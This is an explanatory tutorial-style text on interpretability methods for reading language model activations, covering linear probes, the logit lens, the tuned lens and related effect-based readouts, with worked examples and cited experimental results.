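# Reading a language model's internal states by their predicted downstream effect

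## What it means to read an activation

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes, for every item in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that this item comes next. Along the way, it produces many intermediate results, each a long list of numbers without labels. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside such networks, call these lists activations. Reading an activation means stating what it represents. The statement, called a readout, can be a ranked list of words, a score for a property such as "this text is in Spanish", or a sentence.

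Readouts matter most when a model works something out without writing it down. One example is the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The answer is 8, and the obvious way to reach it is to identify the animal as a spider, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) reports that "spider" appeared in a readout from the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, on this prompt. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens*, a post about an online viewer for model internals, reports much the same for Qwen, an open model, which answers correctly with no written reasoning while "spiders" tops the readout. These results don't show how either model gets to 8. A memorised link between webs and the number eight would give the same answer, and "spider" might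 be in the readout only because webs and spiders often appear together in ordinary text.

### From text to the next token

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and turns each input token into a vector of 1,600 numbers (nostalgebraist, *interpreting GPT*, 2020). That vector then passes through 48 layers. If each word of the spider prompt is one token, the prompt has eleven positions, and GPT-2 computes over five hundred activations to produce a single answer.

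Each layer adds to the vector it receives. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write a standard layer $\ell$ as two additions, leaving out some normalisation steps:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The residual stream is the running vector $h$ at each position. After layer $\ell$, it equals the starting vector plus everything the attention and MLP blocks have added so far. A later block can cancel earlier content by adding its negative, so content present at layer 10 may be gone by layer 30.

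The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Attention moves information between positions. An attention head computes a query vector at the receiving position and compares it with key vectors from that position and all earlier ones. A function called softmax turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then multiplies the value vector from each of those positions by its weight, sums them and adds the result to the receiving position's residual stream.

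Information therefore flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, which limits where a reading can make sense. The activation at "animal" in the spider prompt cannot hold the solution to the riddle, because "that spins webs" comes later. The description is complete at "webs". At "is", where the model must output the number, attention must already have combined the animal with the request for a count of its legs. Each reading thus applies to one layer and one position.

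Two operations turn the last layer's vector $z$ into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The first is a normalisation, which *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes in its common form as $N(z) = \Gamma z / r(z)$, where $r(z)$ is the root mean square of the vector's entries and $\Gamma$ is a learned gain for each entry. The second is multiplication by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per token. A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. The system samples the next token from these probabilities, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes.

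A language model translates its last activation into words but not the activations in its middle layers, so every method of reading those has to supply a translation.

### Derivatives and interventions

A derivative is the rate at which one quantity changes when another changes by a tiny amount. Suppose that raising one number in an activation by 0.01 raises the logit of the token "8" by 0.02. The derivative is then 2. An activation has thousands of entries, and so does any later activation that depends on it. The derivatives of all the later entries with respect to all the earlier ones form a matrix, the Jacobian $J$. If $f$ stands for the whole computation between the two activations, and $\delta$ for a small change to the earlier one, then

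$$f(h + \delta) \approx f(h) + J\delta$$

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that this approximation becomes exact only as $\delta$ shrinks to zero, and that its usable range narrows where $f$ curves sharply. A derivative can therefore predict the effect of a small change well but be unreliable for a large one, such as removing a whole concept. The Jacobian is also specific to one activation, so it changes with the prompt.

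In an intervention, the experimenter actually changes the activation partway through a run, lets the remaining layers compute as usual, and compares the output with that of an unaltered run. For instance, when Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. The downstream computation is exact, but the model might never produce the altered activation by itself.

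### Three questions about one activation

Suppose someone has the activation at the word "is" from a middle layer of the model and wants to know what it contains. They could be asking at least three different questions.

The extraction question is what information a decoder could get out of the activation. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the vectors a language model computes for words in context contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. The argument uses the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal cannot add information to it, and a mild assumption that no information is lost. If the same holds for the spider prompt, a powerful enough decoder could recover "spider" from the model's activations by solving the riddle itself, even at a layer where the model has not solved it.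 It could also recover that the sentence is in English, or that its last word is a verb. The extraction question is very permissive because all of these are correct answers to it.

The output question is what the model will produce, and its answer is 8. Someone can answer it correctly from an early activation by picking up cues that usually precede a given kind of answer. Gurnee and colleagues give a clear example from another prompt, where the model reaches the answer "red" by way of the planet Mars. They trained a reader to match the model's final output, and it gave "red" from 38 per cent of the model's depth onwards, with Mars only lower down its list.

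The effect question is what the activation would cause if it were slightly stronger. Strengthening $h$ by a small fraction $\varepsilon$ means adding $\varepsilon h$, so the predicted change in a later activation is $\varepsilon J h$. The later activation has to come from before the final normalisation, because that step divides the vector by its overall size, so making the last vector 10% larger would not change any logit.

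The answer to the effect question also depends on the text used to measure the effect. In the spider prompt alone, strengthening the "spider" direction should raise the score for "8", provided that the model gets to the number through the animal. Across many unrelated texts, strengthening the same direction would mostly raise the score of the word "spider". Gurnee and colleagues warn that the Jacobian of a single prompt mixes a general disposition to produce a word with the particular use of the concept in that prompt. They average over a thousand prompts to isolate the general disposition, and the answer to the effect question is then "spider".

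*J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, compares two ways of reading the same activations in Gemma-3-4b, a small open model with 34 layers, and gets different results. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". A readout of averaged effects ranks "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24, then shifts to "legs" and "claws" at layer 25. The other readout treats the activations as if they came from the model's last layer. It gives "been", "not" and "a" in the lower layers, "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. Neither list is a mistake, since "been" and "eight" are reasonable words to follow "has", while "spiders" is a poor next word but a better description of what the sentence is about.

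Direct decoding covers any method that addresses the extraction question by reading an activation for what one can get out of it, without reference to what the activation does later in the model. Effect-based reading addresses the output question or the effect question, and reads an activation by the later activations, outputs or causal effects it is predicted to produce. Some effect-based methods learn to predict outputs, and these can succeed by using a cue that accompanies "8" but plays no part in producing it. A derivative instead follows the model's own computation forward from the activation. Barez and colleagues divide the methods by this difference, so they group trained output predictors with direct decoding as correlational methods. Either grouping is defensible, provided that readers don't treat a successful prediction as evidence of a cause.

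### Two kinds of false positive

Most disputes over readouts concern whether an activation contains some content and whether the model uses that content, two questions that are easy to confuse.

A readout can include content that is absent from the activation. Barez and colleagues describe how this happens with probes, which are classifiers trained to detect a chosen property in activations. A probe may respond to something that is only correlated with the property, as word frequency is with part of speech, and a flexible enough probe can score well by fitting noise. Similarly, a probe for "spider" might respond to the word "webs" in any sentence.

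A readout can also name content that is present but unused. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model passages in various languages and set it different tasks. The name of the language appeared in the readout about equally often whether the model had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, or simply continue the passage. With a Spanish passage, replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the activations changed the model's answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when it had to name a famous author, but its continuation of the passage stayed in fluent Spanish. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from "Spanish" in the readout that this representation was steering the continuation, even though the readout was accurate and came from an effect-based method. An effect averaged over other texts does not guarantee an effect in the text at hand. The model plainly uses the passage's language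 when continuing it, but through some other representation.

This is why a claim that something is "used" should name the task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a criterion from the philosopher Harding, who holds that an activation pattern represents something for a task only if the system uses that information to perform the task. The paper objects that tying representation to tasks makes claims about it less general, and so less useful as explanations. The objection is fair, but the Spanish case suggests accepting that loss of generality, since the same direction mattered for naming an author but not for writing the next sentence. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), which studies models that take images as well as text, likewise treats the use of a concept as something to test separately, by intervention.

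A readout can also give a false negative, missing content that the activation holds. In another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, a model continued passages with a fixed line width and broke its lines at about the right column, but no numbers appeared in the readout. When asked how many characters a line had, the model answered 46, and number tokens appeared in the readout at twenty positions. The model had the information while continuing the passages, but in a form that the readout did not cover. Barez and colleagues note that low probe accuracy is similarly ambiguous, because the property may be absent or the probe may be too simple to find it.

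The other false negative is to conclude that the model does not use some content when it does. This typically happens when an experimenter removes the content and the output does not change. For example, the model may still answer 8 after the experimenter removes the direction for "spider" because there is a second copy of the concept elsewhere in the activations, or because another pathway through the model produces the same answer.

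### The order of work

These errors call for different checks, and the cheap checks should come before the expensive ones.

1. Choose a reader that fits the question. A probe for "spider" suits someone who already suspects a spider. A ranked list over the whole vocabulary suits someone who does not know what to look for.
2. Fit the reader on text other than the prompts under study. A probe needs labelled examples, an output predictor needs the model's own output probabilities, and an averaged derivative needs a body of ordinary text.
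3. Read, having fixed the layers and positions beforehand. Ten top words at each of 25 layers and eleven positions make 2,750 places for "spider" to turn up, and some interesting word will nearly always turn up somewhere.
4. Screen the reading while leaving the model alone. If "spider" appears just as strongly for "The number of letters in the word webs is", it says little about how the model counts legs.
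5. Intervene, with a specific prediction. Putting "ant" in place of "spider" should produce 6. An answer that merely stops being 8 is much weaker evidence, because almost any damage to the activation could do that.
6. State the claim no more broadly than the tests allow, with the model, layer, position and task. A probe result alone supports the statement that an activation encodes a property. A successful exchange supports the further statement that the model used the concept on that prompt, and extending this to other prompts takes the same test on those prompts.

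## Decoding an activation directly: linear probes and the logit lens

The two most common ways to decode an activation directly are linear probes and the logit lens. A linear probe is trained on labelled examples to detect one property. The logit lens needs no labelled examples because it reuses the model's own last step to rank the whole vocabulary.

### Training a linear probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents a text as being about spiders. They collect texts, label each one 1 or 0, run the model on all of them and save one activation per text, always from the same layer. The probe consists of a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$, and it turns an activation $h$ into a probability:

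$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training leaves the language model alone and adjusts only $w$ and $b$, so as to minimise the cross-entropy between the labels $y_i$ and the probabilities $p_i$:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

This loss is largest when the probe assigns high probability to the wrong label. With more than two labels, $w$ becomes a matrix with one row per label, and a softmax replaces $\sigma$. A common shortcut is to skip the optimisation and use the mean activation of the positive examples minus the mean activation of the negative examples as the probe's direction.

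The token position to probe depends on the question. To predict how a model will respond, researchers usually read the activation at the last token of the prompt. To classify a whole text, they can average the probe's scores over all positions. Researchers rarely know the best layer beforehand. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, use one from the middle of the model, while *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares layers by how well their probes perform on examples held out of training.

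*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used a linear probe to predict whether Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, would answer a prompt or ask for clarification. The probe's input was the activation at the last prompt token, before the model had written anything. The model answered 58 of the 100 prompts, which all involved a conflict of values, and asked for clarification on the other 42. Each activation has 8,192 entries, so with 100 examples a linear probe can fit any labels perfectly, including random ones. The study therefore penalised large weights, scored the probe only on prompts it had not trained on, and repeated the entire procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels. Balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 0.5, was 0.63 at layer 0 and 0.74 at layer 20, and stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76. From layer 16 onwards, accuracy was higher with the real labels than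 in any of the 200 shuffled runs.

### What a high accuracy leaves open

A result like this rules out a probe that has merely fitted noise. It shows that a linear function can extract the label from the activation, at least for texts similar to the training set. But the probe may be relying on a simpler clue, such as the identity of the current word, so the result doesn't show that the model represents the property itself.

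In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a way to measure this. They trained probes to recover parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained probes on a control task, for which they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and used that tag in every sentence. "Love" might always be tagged as a preposition, for instance. Because these tags are arbitrary, a probe can only succeed by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

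| Probe | Activations from | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | ELMo, first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear | ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained network on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The probe with a hidden layer gains a tenth of a point on the real task, but it learns arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. More surprisingly, probes are more accurate on the first layer but more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to recover from the first layer, which would help a probe there even if that layer represented grammar no better. The last row supports this explanation, since a probe reached 96.3% accuracy even on a network that had learned nothing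 from context.

Selectivity also helps in designing a probe. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units raised the one-hidden-layer probe's selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, a popular safeguard that randomly zeroes some of a probe's inputs during training, did not raise selectivity, which was 4.1.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* criticises selectivity because the control task hardly resembles language. In real English "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best model for the task is a pure memoriser. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes to measure instead how compactly the labels can be encoded using the activations, which penalises a probe for needing many examples or a complicated rule. It argues that this measure, unlike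 selectivity, doesn't depend on tuning the probe. These are good reasons not to treat 26.0 as an absolute quantity of grammar in ELMo. Researchers can still use selectivity for its original purpose, which was to check whether a given probe could have reached its score by memorising words.

### Controls in current practice

Probes can use shortcuts other than memorised words, and recent studies design their controls around the shortcut most likely in their own data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One of the study's controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position.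 All 50 of the main probes beat this control, with an AUROC about 0.28 higher on average for one model and 0.26 higher for another. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

*Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for signs that a model saw a benchmark's questions during training, adds a baseline with no access to the model, the strongest classifier the researcher can build from surface differences between the two sets of questions. *From Behavior to Mechanism* uses a second model as a similar baseline. A probe on the large model predicted that model's responses with an accuracy of 0.866. A probe on a 1-billion-parameter Llama, which had never produced those responses, still reached 0.72, because the prompts that drew requests for clarification were more ambiguous. Only the remaining 14 points could reflect something specific to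 the large model, and the paper acknowledges that some of them may come from the large model encoding the same prompt in more detail.

Another test is to run the probe on unfamiliar text. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, earlier probes for whether a statement is true failed even on negated sentences, evidently because they had learned a feature that correlated with truth in their training data. The study therefore gives more weight to performance on new kinds of text than on text like the training set.

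A probe's results can depend heavily on the wording of the prompts used to build it. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined difference-of-means probes for whether a model represents that it is being evaluated. These probes contrast prompts that announce a test with prompts that read like ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each and combined them into 36 pairs around identical task text. Two directions built from the same pair of wordings on different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Directions from different pairs averaged 0.37. Across four models, the correlation between model size and probe score ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive depending on the pair. A probe built from a single pair of wordings is therefore weak evidence of how models compare, since the choice of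 pair can determine whether larger models appear to represent evaluation more or less clearly.

None of these controls can establish that the model uses what the probe finds, which takes an intervention.

### How the logit lens works

The logit lens takes an activation from the middle of the model and treats it as if it were the last one:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

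The logit lens uses the model's own normalisation and unembedding matrix $W_U$, so it needs no training. The idea comes from nostalgebraist's *interpreting GPT*. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into token scores at the end. Vectors at both ends of the residual stream can therefore be read as tokens, and nostalgebraist tried reading the vectors in between the same way.

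The logit lens was informative, although early layers often gave nonsense. Later layers gave words of the right general kind and then the final prediction, often well before the last layer. After "GPT-3, an aut", where the right continuation is "oregressive", the lens at first gave "oreceptor". In another text, the phrase "when people say plasma" occurred twice, and the second "plasma" became the top prediction only in the very last layers, even though the model could have copied it from the sentence before.

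The logit lens would not work on every network. As nostalgebraist notes, a network could rotate its vectors at every layer, undo the rotation whenever it needed to read them, and compute exactly what GPT-2 computes. The intermediate vectors would hold the same information, but the unembedding would turn them into gibberish. Real models tend not to do this, and nostalgebraist offers two reasons. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so keeping the same coordinates is the easiest thing to learn. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

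### Between decoding and effect

The residual stream makes it possible to say exactly what the lens leaves out. If $F_k$ is everything that layer $k$ adds, the last activation is

$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k(h_{k-1})$$

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the logit lens as setting this sum to zero. Near the end of the model only a few terms remain, so dropping them usually introduces little error. At the last layer none remain, and the lens reproduces the model's output exactly. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) checks this equality on every prompt, which is an easy way to catch a mistake in the code.

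The same formula gives the lens a causal meaning. The final logits are the unembedding of $h_L$, so they split into a part straight from $h_\ell$ and a part from what later layers add. The first part is called the direct effect because it travels along the residual stream without passing through any later layer. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) shows that unembedding a layer's output measures its direct effect, provided that the normalisation divides by the size of the last activation. The logit lens divides by the size of $h_\ell$ instead. With the normalisation used in most current models, this changes the probabilities but not the order of the tokens.

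An activation's total effect also includes whatever later layers do with it. In terms of the Jacobian, differentiating the formula above gives

$$J = I + \frac{\partial}{\partial h_\ell}\sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k(h_{k-1})$$

and the logit lens keeps the identity matrix $I$ and discards the rest. In the spider prompt, the discarded part contains any step by which later layers turn "spider" into 8. The lens can show "spider" at a middle layer only if the model already stores the concept there in roughly the direction that the unembedding uses for that word. It assumes, in other words, that all layers share the last layer's coordinates.

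The logit lens therefore falls between direct decoding and reading by downstream effect. It counts as direct decoding because it ignores everything that later layers compute. But unlike a probe's scores, its scores measure a real effect on the output, through the direct path alone. How well this direct effect matches the total effect depends on the layer. McGrath and colleagues compared the two in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements and found that they were poorly correlated in all but the late layers. When they replaced the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer often partly compensated.

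*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) gives practical evidence for the effect-based approach. Steering means adding a direction to the activations to push the output towards a chosen answer. Across 24 sets of prompts with two possible answers each, Billa measured how often the logit lens ranked the right answer first at its best layer, and how far steering could raise the probability of a chosen answer. The rank correlation between the two was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. This high correlation depended on closely matched prompts, and across a handful of dissimilar tasks it was only 0.18 and not statistically significant. The answers were also always the next token, where the direct path matters most.

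### Where the logit lens fails

The best-known failure of the logit lens is in early layers. Billa tested the lens on five kinds of task, including arithmetic and naming the country of a capital city, and found that it never ranked the right answer first in layers 0 to 15 of the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B. Accuracy then rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. *Semantic Gravity Wells*, which studies models told not to say a particular word, likewise found that the forbidden word's probability was close to zero in layers 0 to 21 of a 28-layer model.

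A low score does not mean that the information is missing. Billa also trained a small nonlinear network to correct the activations before unembedding them, and on sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," the network was right 91% of the time at layer 5. Billa concludes that the model encodes the answer early in a nonlinear form. But Hewitt and Liang's worry applies here, because a trained network can itself learn that Thursday follows Wednesday. On the capital cities, the network reached 100% where the model's own top answer was right only 60% of the time, so it may well have learned some of the answers from its labels. The lens's 0% and the network's 91% therefore don't establish at which layer the model computes the next day.

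Gurnee and colleagues' *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the logit lens with the Jacobian lens, the readout of averaged effects mentioned earlier, on prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step. It numbers layers from 0 to 100 by depth. The words below are the top readouts, from lower to higher layers, before both methods settle on the next token.

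| Prompt | Logit lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered "red" by way of Mars | Fragments such as "vah", "valea" and "general" below layer 58, then "Mars", then "red" | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |
| Multilingual question about an opposite | "opposite", then "big" or "large" | The same, with "Chinese" appearing one layer earlier |
| Silent arithmetic | "nine", then "seven" | "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine", then "seven" |
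| Protein sequence, or a face drawn in text characters | Mostly noise | A coherent series of intermediate concepts |

On the Mars question, the logit lens shows both the planet and the colour in the upper layers, but it misses the earlier stage, where the model represents that the question is about a colour. A reader who relied only on the decoded fragments might conclude that nothing relevant was happening below layer 58.

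The lens is also biased towards some tokens. Belrose and colleagues averaged its probabilities over a large body of text and compared them with the averages of the model's final output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. They would have matched if the lens were only a less certain version of the output. For comparison, the final outputs of a 160-million-parameter model and a 12-billion-parameter model from the same family differed by 0.0068 bits. A word may therefore appear near the top of a readout because the lens favours it on any text.

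*Week 1*, the opening unit of Northeastern University's course on interpretability, discusses French-to-Chinese translation, where the logit lens often gives English words in a model's middle layers. The model may pass through English on the way, or an unembedding trained mostly on English text may turn almost any vector into English words. The logit lens output alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

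The logit lens barely works in some models. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, two open models, the top token was often the one the model had just read. In GPT-2, by contrast, nostalgebraist had found that intermediate readouts almost never looked like the input. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, nothing interpretable appeared before layer 21. Passing the activation through the model's last layer before unembedding helped only partly. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) still lists BLOOM and OPT as models on which the lens fails entirely.

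Belrose and colleagues give two reasons for these failures. First, later layers may add a vector whose average is far from zero, so an activation taken before those layers is unlike what the unembedding normally receives. Second, the coordinates drift across layers. The statistical relations between an activation's entries differ more the further apart two layers are, often with a sharp change at the last layer. Their remedy, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer.

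### Choosing between a probe and the logit lens

A probe is the right choice for tracking one known concept with little computation, especially a concept with no single word for it. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini, Google's main language model. The model computes the activations anyway, so a linear probe adds only a multiplication and a sum at each token. Their best probes, which add a small network and attention-like weights, performed about as well as a separate language model reading the prompts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has put such probes into use. As with the truth probes, the main weakness was poor generalization. Earlier designs trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. Kramár and colleagues improved performance by having the probe respond to the highest-scoring stretch of text,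 so that averaging over the whole prompt doesn't hide a short harmful passage.

For this purpose, it doesn't matter much whether Gemini uses the direction that the probe found. The probe only has to raise an alarm at the right times, so a correlation is enough as long as it holds on real traffic.

The logit lens is the better choice for an open-ended search when there is no time or data to fit anything. Gurnee and colleagues found it very useful in practice, and found that it shows much the same content as the Jacobian lens in the layers where it works. Those are the late layers, so a careful user uses it only there. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, limits its logit lens analysis to the last ten layers and treats the results as evidence of what can be decoded, not of causes. On an unfamiliar model, it makes sense to try the lens on ordinary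 text first, because if it mostly repeats the input, as it does in BLOOM, it won't help with a hard prompt.

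## Training a reader to predict later layers and outputs: the tuned lens and its relatives

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to undo the changes of coordinates that make the logit lens fail in early layers. The software's documentation, FAR and EleutherAI's *Tuned Lens*, describes these changes as rotation, shifting and stretching. The method fits one map per layer and scores each map by how well its readout predicts the model's final output. The readouts are much cleaner than the logit lens's, but predicting the output is not the same as showing the steps that lead to it.

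### How the tuned lens works

The map for layer $\ell$ consists of a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$, known as the bias. The lens applies the map to the activation and then proceeds exactly like the logit lens:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

The bias, a constant vector, corrects for shifts by adding an estimate of later layers' average contribution. The matrix corrects for rotation and stretching, including in layers where a few entries vary far more than the rest. In Pythia 12B, an open model, two such entries appear at layer 4 and dominate the statistics from there on. The matrix and bias together form an affine map, which is the same for every prompt and position.

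Training has four steps:

1. Run the model on ordinary text. At each position, save the activation from every layer and the model's final distribution $p$ over the next token.
2. Compute the lens's distribution $q_\ell$ from each activation.
3. Measure how far $q_\ell$ is from $p$ with the KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_\ell) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)}$, where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and large when the lens gives little probability to a token that the model considers likely.
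4. Adjust $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to reduce the average divergence, leaving the model and its unembedding unchanged.

Belrose and colleagues started every matrix at the identity, so training began from the logit lens. Where they could, they used text held out from the model's own training data. They trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens in total. Training a full set of maps took less than an hour on one machine with eight A40 GPUs.

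Keeping the model's own unembedding also leaves far fewer parameters to train. For the largest GPT-2, each layer's $A_\ell$ has 2.56 million entries, while a new unembedding for that layer would have about 80 million. Belrose and colleagues found that new unembeddings took longer to train and often predicted worse.

### Why the target is the model's output

Training a lens to match the model's output doesn't reward it for correcting the model's mistakes, but training it on the token that actually comes next in the text does. Suppose a model wrongly gives Sydney as the capital of Australia. A lens trained on real text could learn to produce "Canberra" from the activation for "Australia", and its readout would then suggest that the model had learned the right answer. Billa's correction network named capitals more accurately than the model itself, and it may have learned the right answers in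 this way.

A lens at layer 10 can learn to predict a conclusion that the model reaches only at layer 30, if layer 10 contains clues to it. This is possible because the lens's training target comes from the last layer, so it reflects everything the layers in between computed. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) argues that the lens cannot learn anything beyond what the model has already computed, which is true of the model as a whole but not of the layer under study.

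### The 2023 results and their causal test

Belrose and colleagues tested the lens on models with up to 20 billion parameters, which was large for open models at the time. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens throughout, meaning that it gave the actual next token a higher probability on average. It also had much less bias towards particular tokens. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave plausible predictions in layers where the logit lens gave nothing interpretable.

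A tuned lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, with at most 0.3 bits per byte of extra divergence on general text and no significant loss on conversations. Researchers can therefore often reuse a lens after training the model further.

Good predictions don't show that the lens relies on the same information as the model, so Belrose and colleagues also devised a causal test. They called it causal basis extraction. It first finds the directions in activation space that matter most to the lens. The influence of a direction $v$ on a function $f$ is the average change in the function's output when one erases that direction:

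$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h,v))\big)\big]$$

Here $r(h,v)$ replaces the component of $h$ along $v$ with its average over the dataset, because setting it to zero could produce an activation unlike any that normally occurs in the model. The algorithm finds the direction with the most influence on the lens, then the most influential direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. The experimenters then erased each direction in the model itself and measured the change in the final output.

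At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model was 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens and little on the model. A second test, on Pythia 160M, replaced the ten most important directions with their values from another text and compared the resulting changes in the lens's output and the model's output. The two changes agreed better in later layers, and somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

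This is good evidence that the tuned lens doesn't rely on features that the model ignores. It doesn't show whether the words in a readout describe what the model is computing at that layer. For example, a direction meaning "the answer is a colour" would influence both the model and the lens, and the lens could use it to predict "red" without picking up anything about how the model chooses between colours.

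### Predicting a later activation or a later token

Two other methods from 2023 also train a simple map on activations, but with different targets. Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, predicted the activation at a later layer $\ell'$ from the one at layer $\ell$. They fitted a matrix by least squares:

$$\min_A \sum_s \big\|A\,h_\ell^{(s)} - h_{\ell'}^{(s)}\big\|^2$$

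The sum is over 9,000 Wikipedia sentences, with one random position from each. The regression has no bias term, and solving it by ordinary least squares takes far less computation than training a tuned lens. But squared error penalizes mistakes of the same size equally, whether or not they would change the predicted word.

The researchers unembedded the activations predicted for the last layer of the 48-layer GPT-2. In early layers, the top token matched the model's final choice 28 to 45% of the time. Up to layer 44, the match rate was more than 20 percentage points higher than when they unembedded the unmodified activation. They also fitted maps for BERT, a model that fills in missing words, and checked 1,250 readouts by hand. Of the top five words, 85.4% were grammatical in the sentence, compared with 52.8% without the map.

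In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked whether one activation also predicts tokens further ahead. For example, GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers, continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York", and they tested whether the activation at "in" already reveals "York". They trained linear maps to predict either the last-layer activation at the following position or its token scores directly. They also tried using the model itself as the reader, by transplanting the activation into a run on an unrelated prompt and letting the remaining layers compute the continuation. That prompt consists of ten vectors trained to make the continuation match the original one.

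This learned prompt predicted the second token ahead with over 48% accuracy at its best layers. The linear maps reached only 20 to 30% for most kinds of token at layer 14, and a bigram table, which predicts each token from the one before it, scored 20.1%. Accuracy for the second token ahead peaked in the middle layers, while accuracy for the next token peaked at the last layer.

The bigram comparison is especially important here because the learned-prompt reader also receives the intervening token, so it already has "New" as input when it predicts "York". The improvement from 20.1% to 48% is still substantial and suggests that the activation contributes something beyond common word pairs. However, a transplant at layer 14 passes through 14 more layers, which may compute much of the prediction. The result therefore shows that the activation is enough for the model to arrive at "York", but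 not that layer 14 already represents it. Pal and colleagues tested only English text, one model and positions where the model had predicted the next token correctly.

### Skipping to the answer

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a serious problem with the tuned lens on prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step. On the Mars question, the tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 of 100 onwards. On a protein sequence, it gives the next letter. On a poem and on a face drawn in text characters, it gives blank space. The intermediate concepts sometimes appear further down the list, below predictions of the output.

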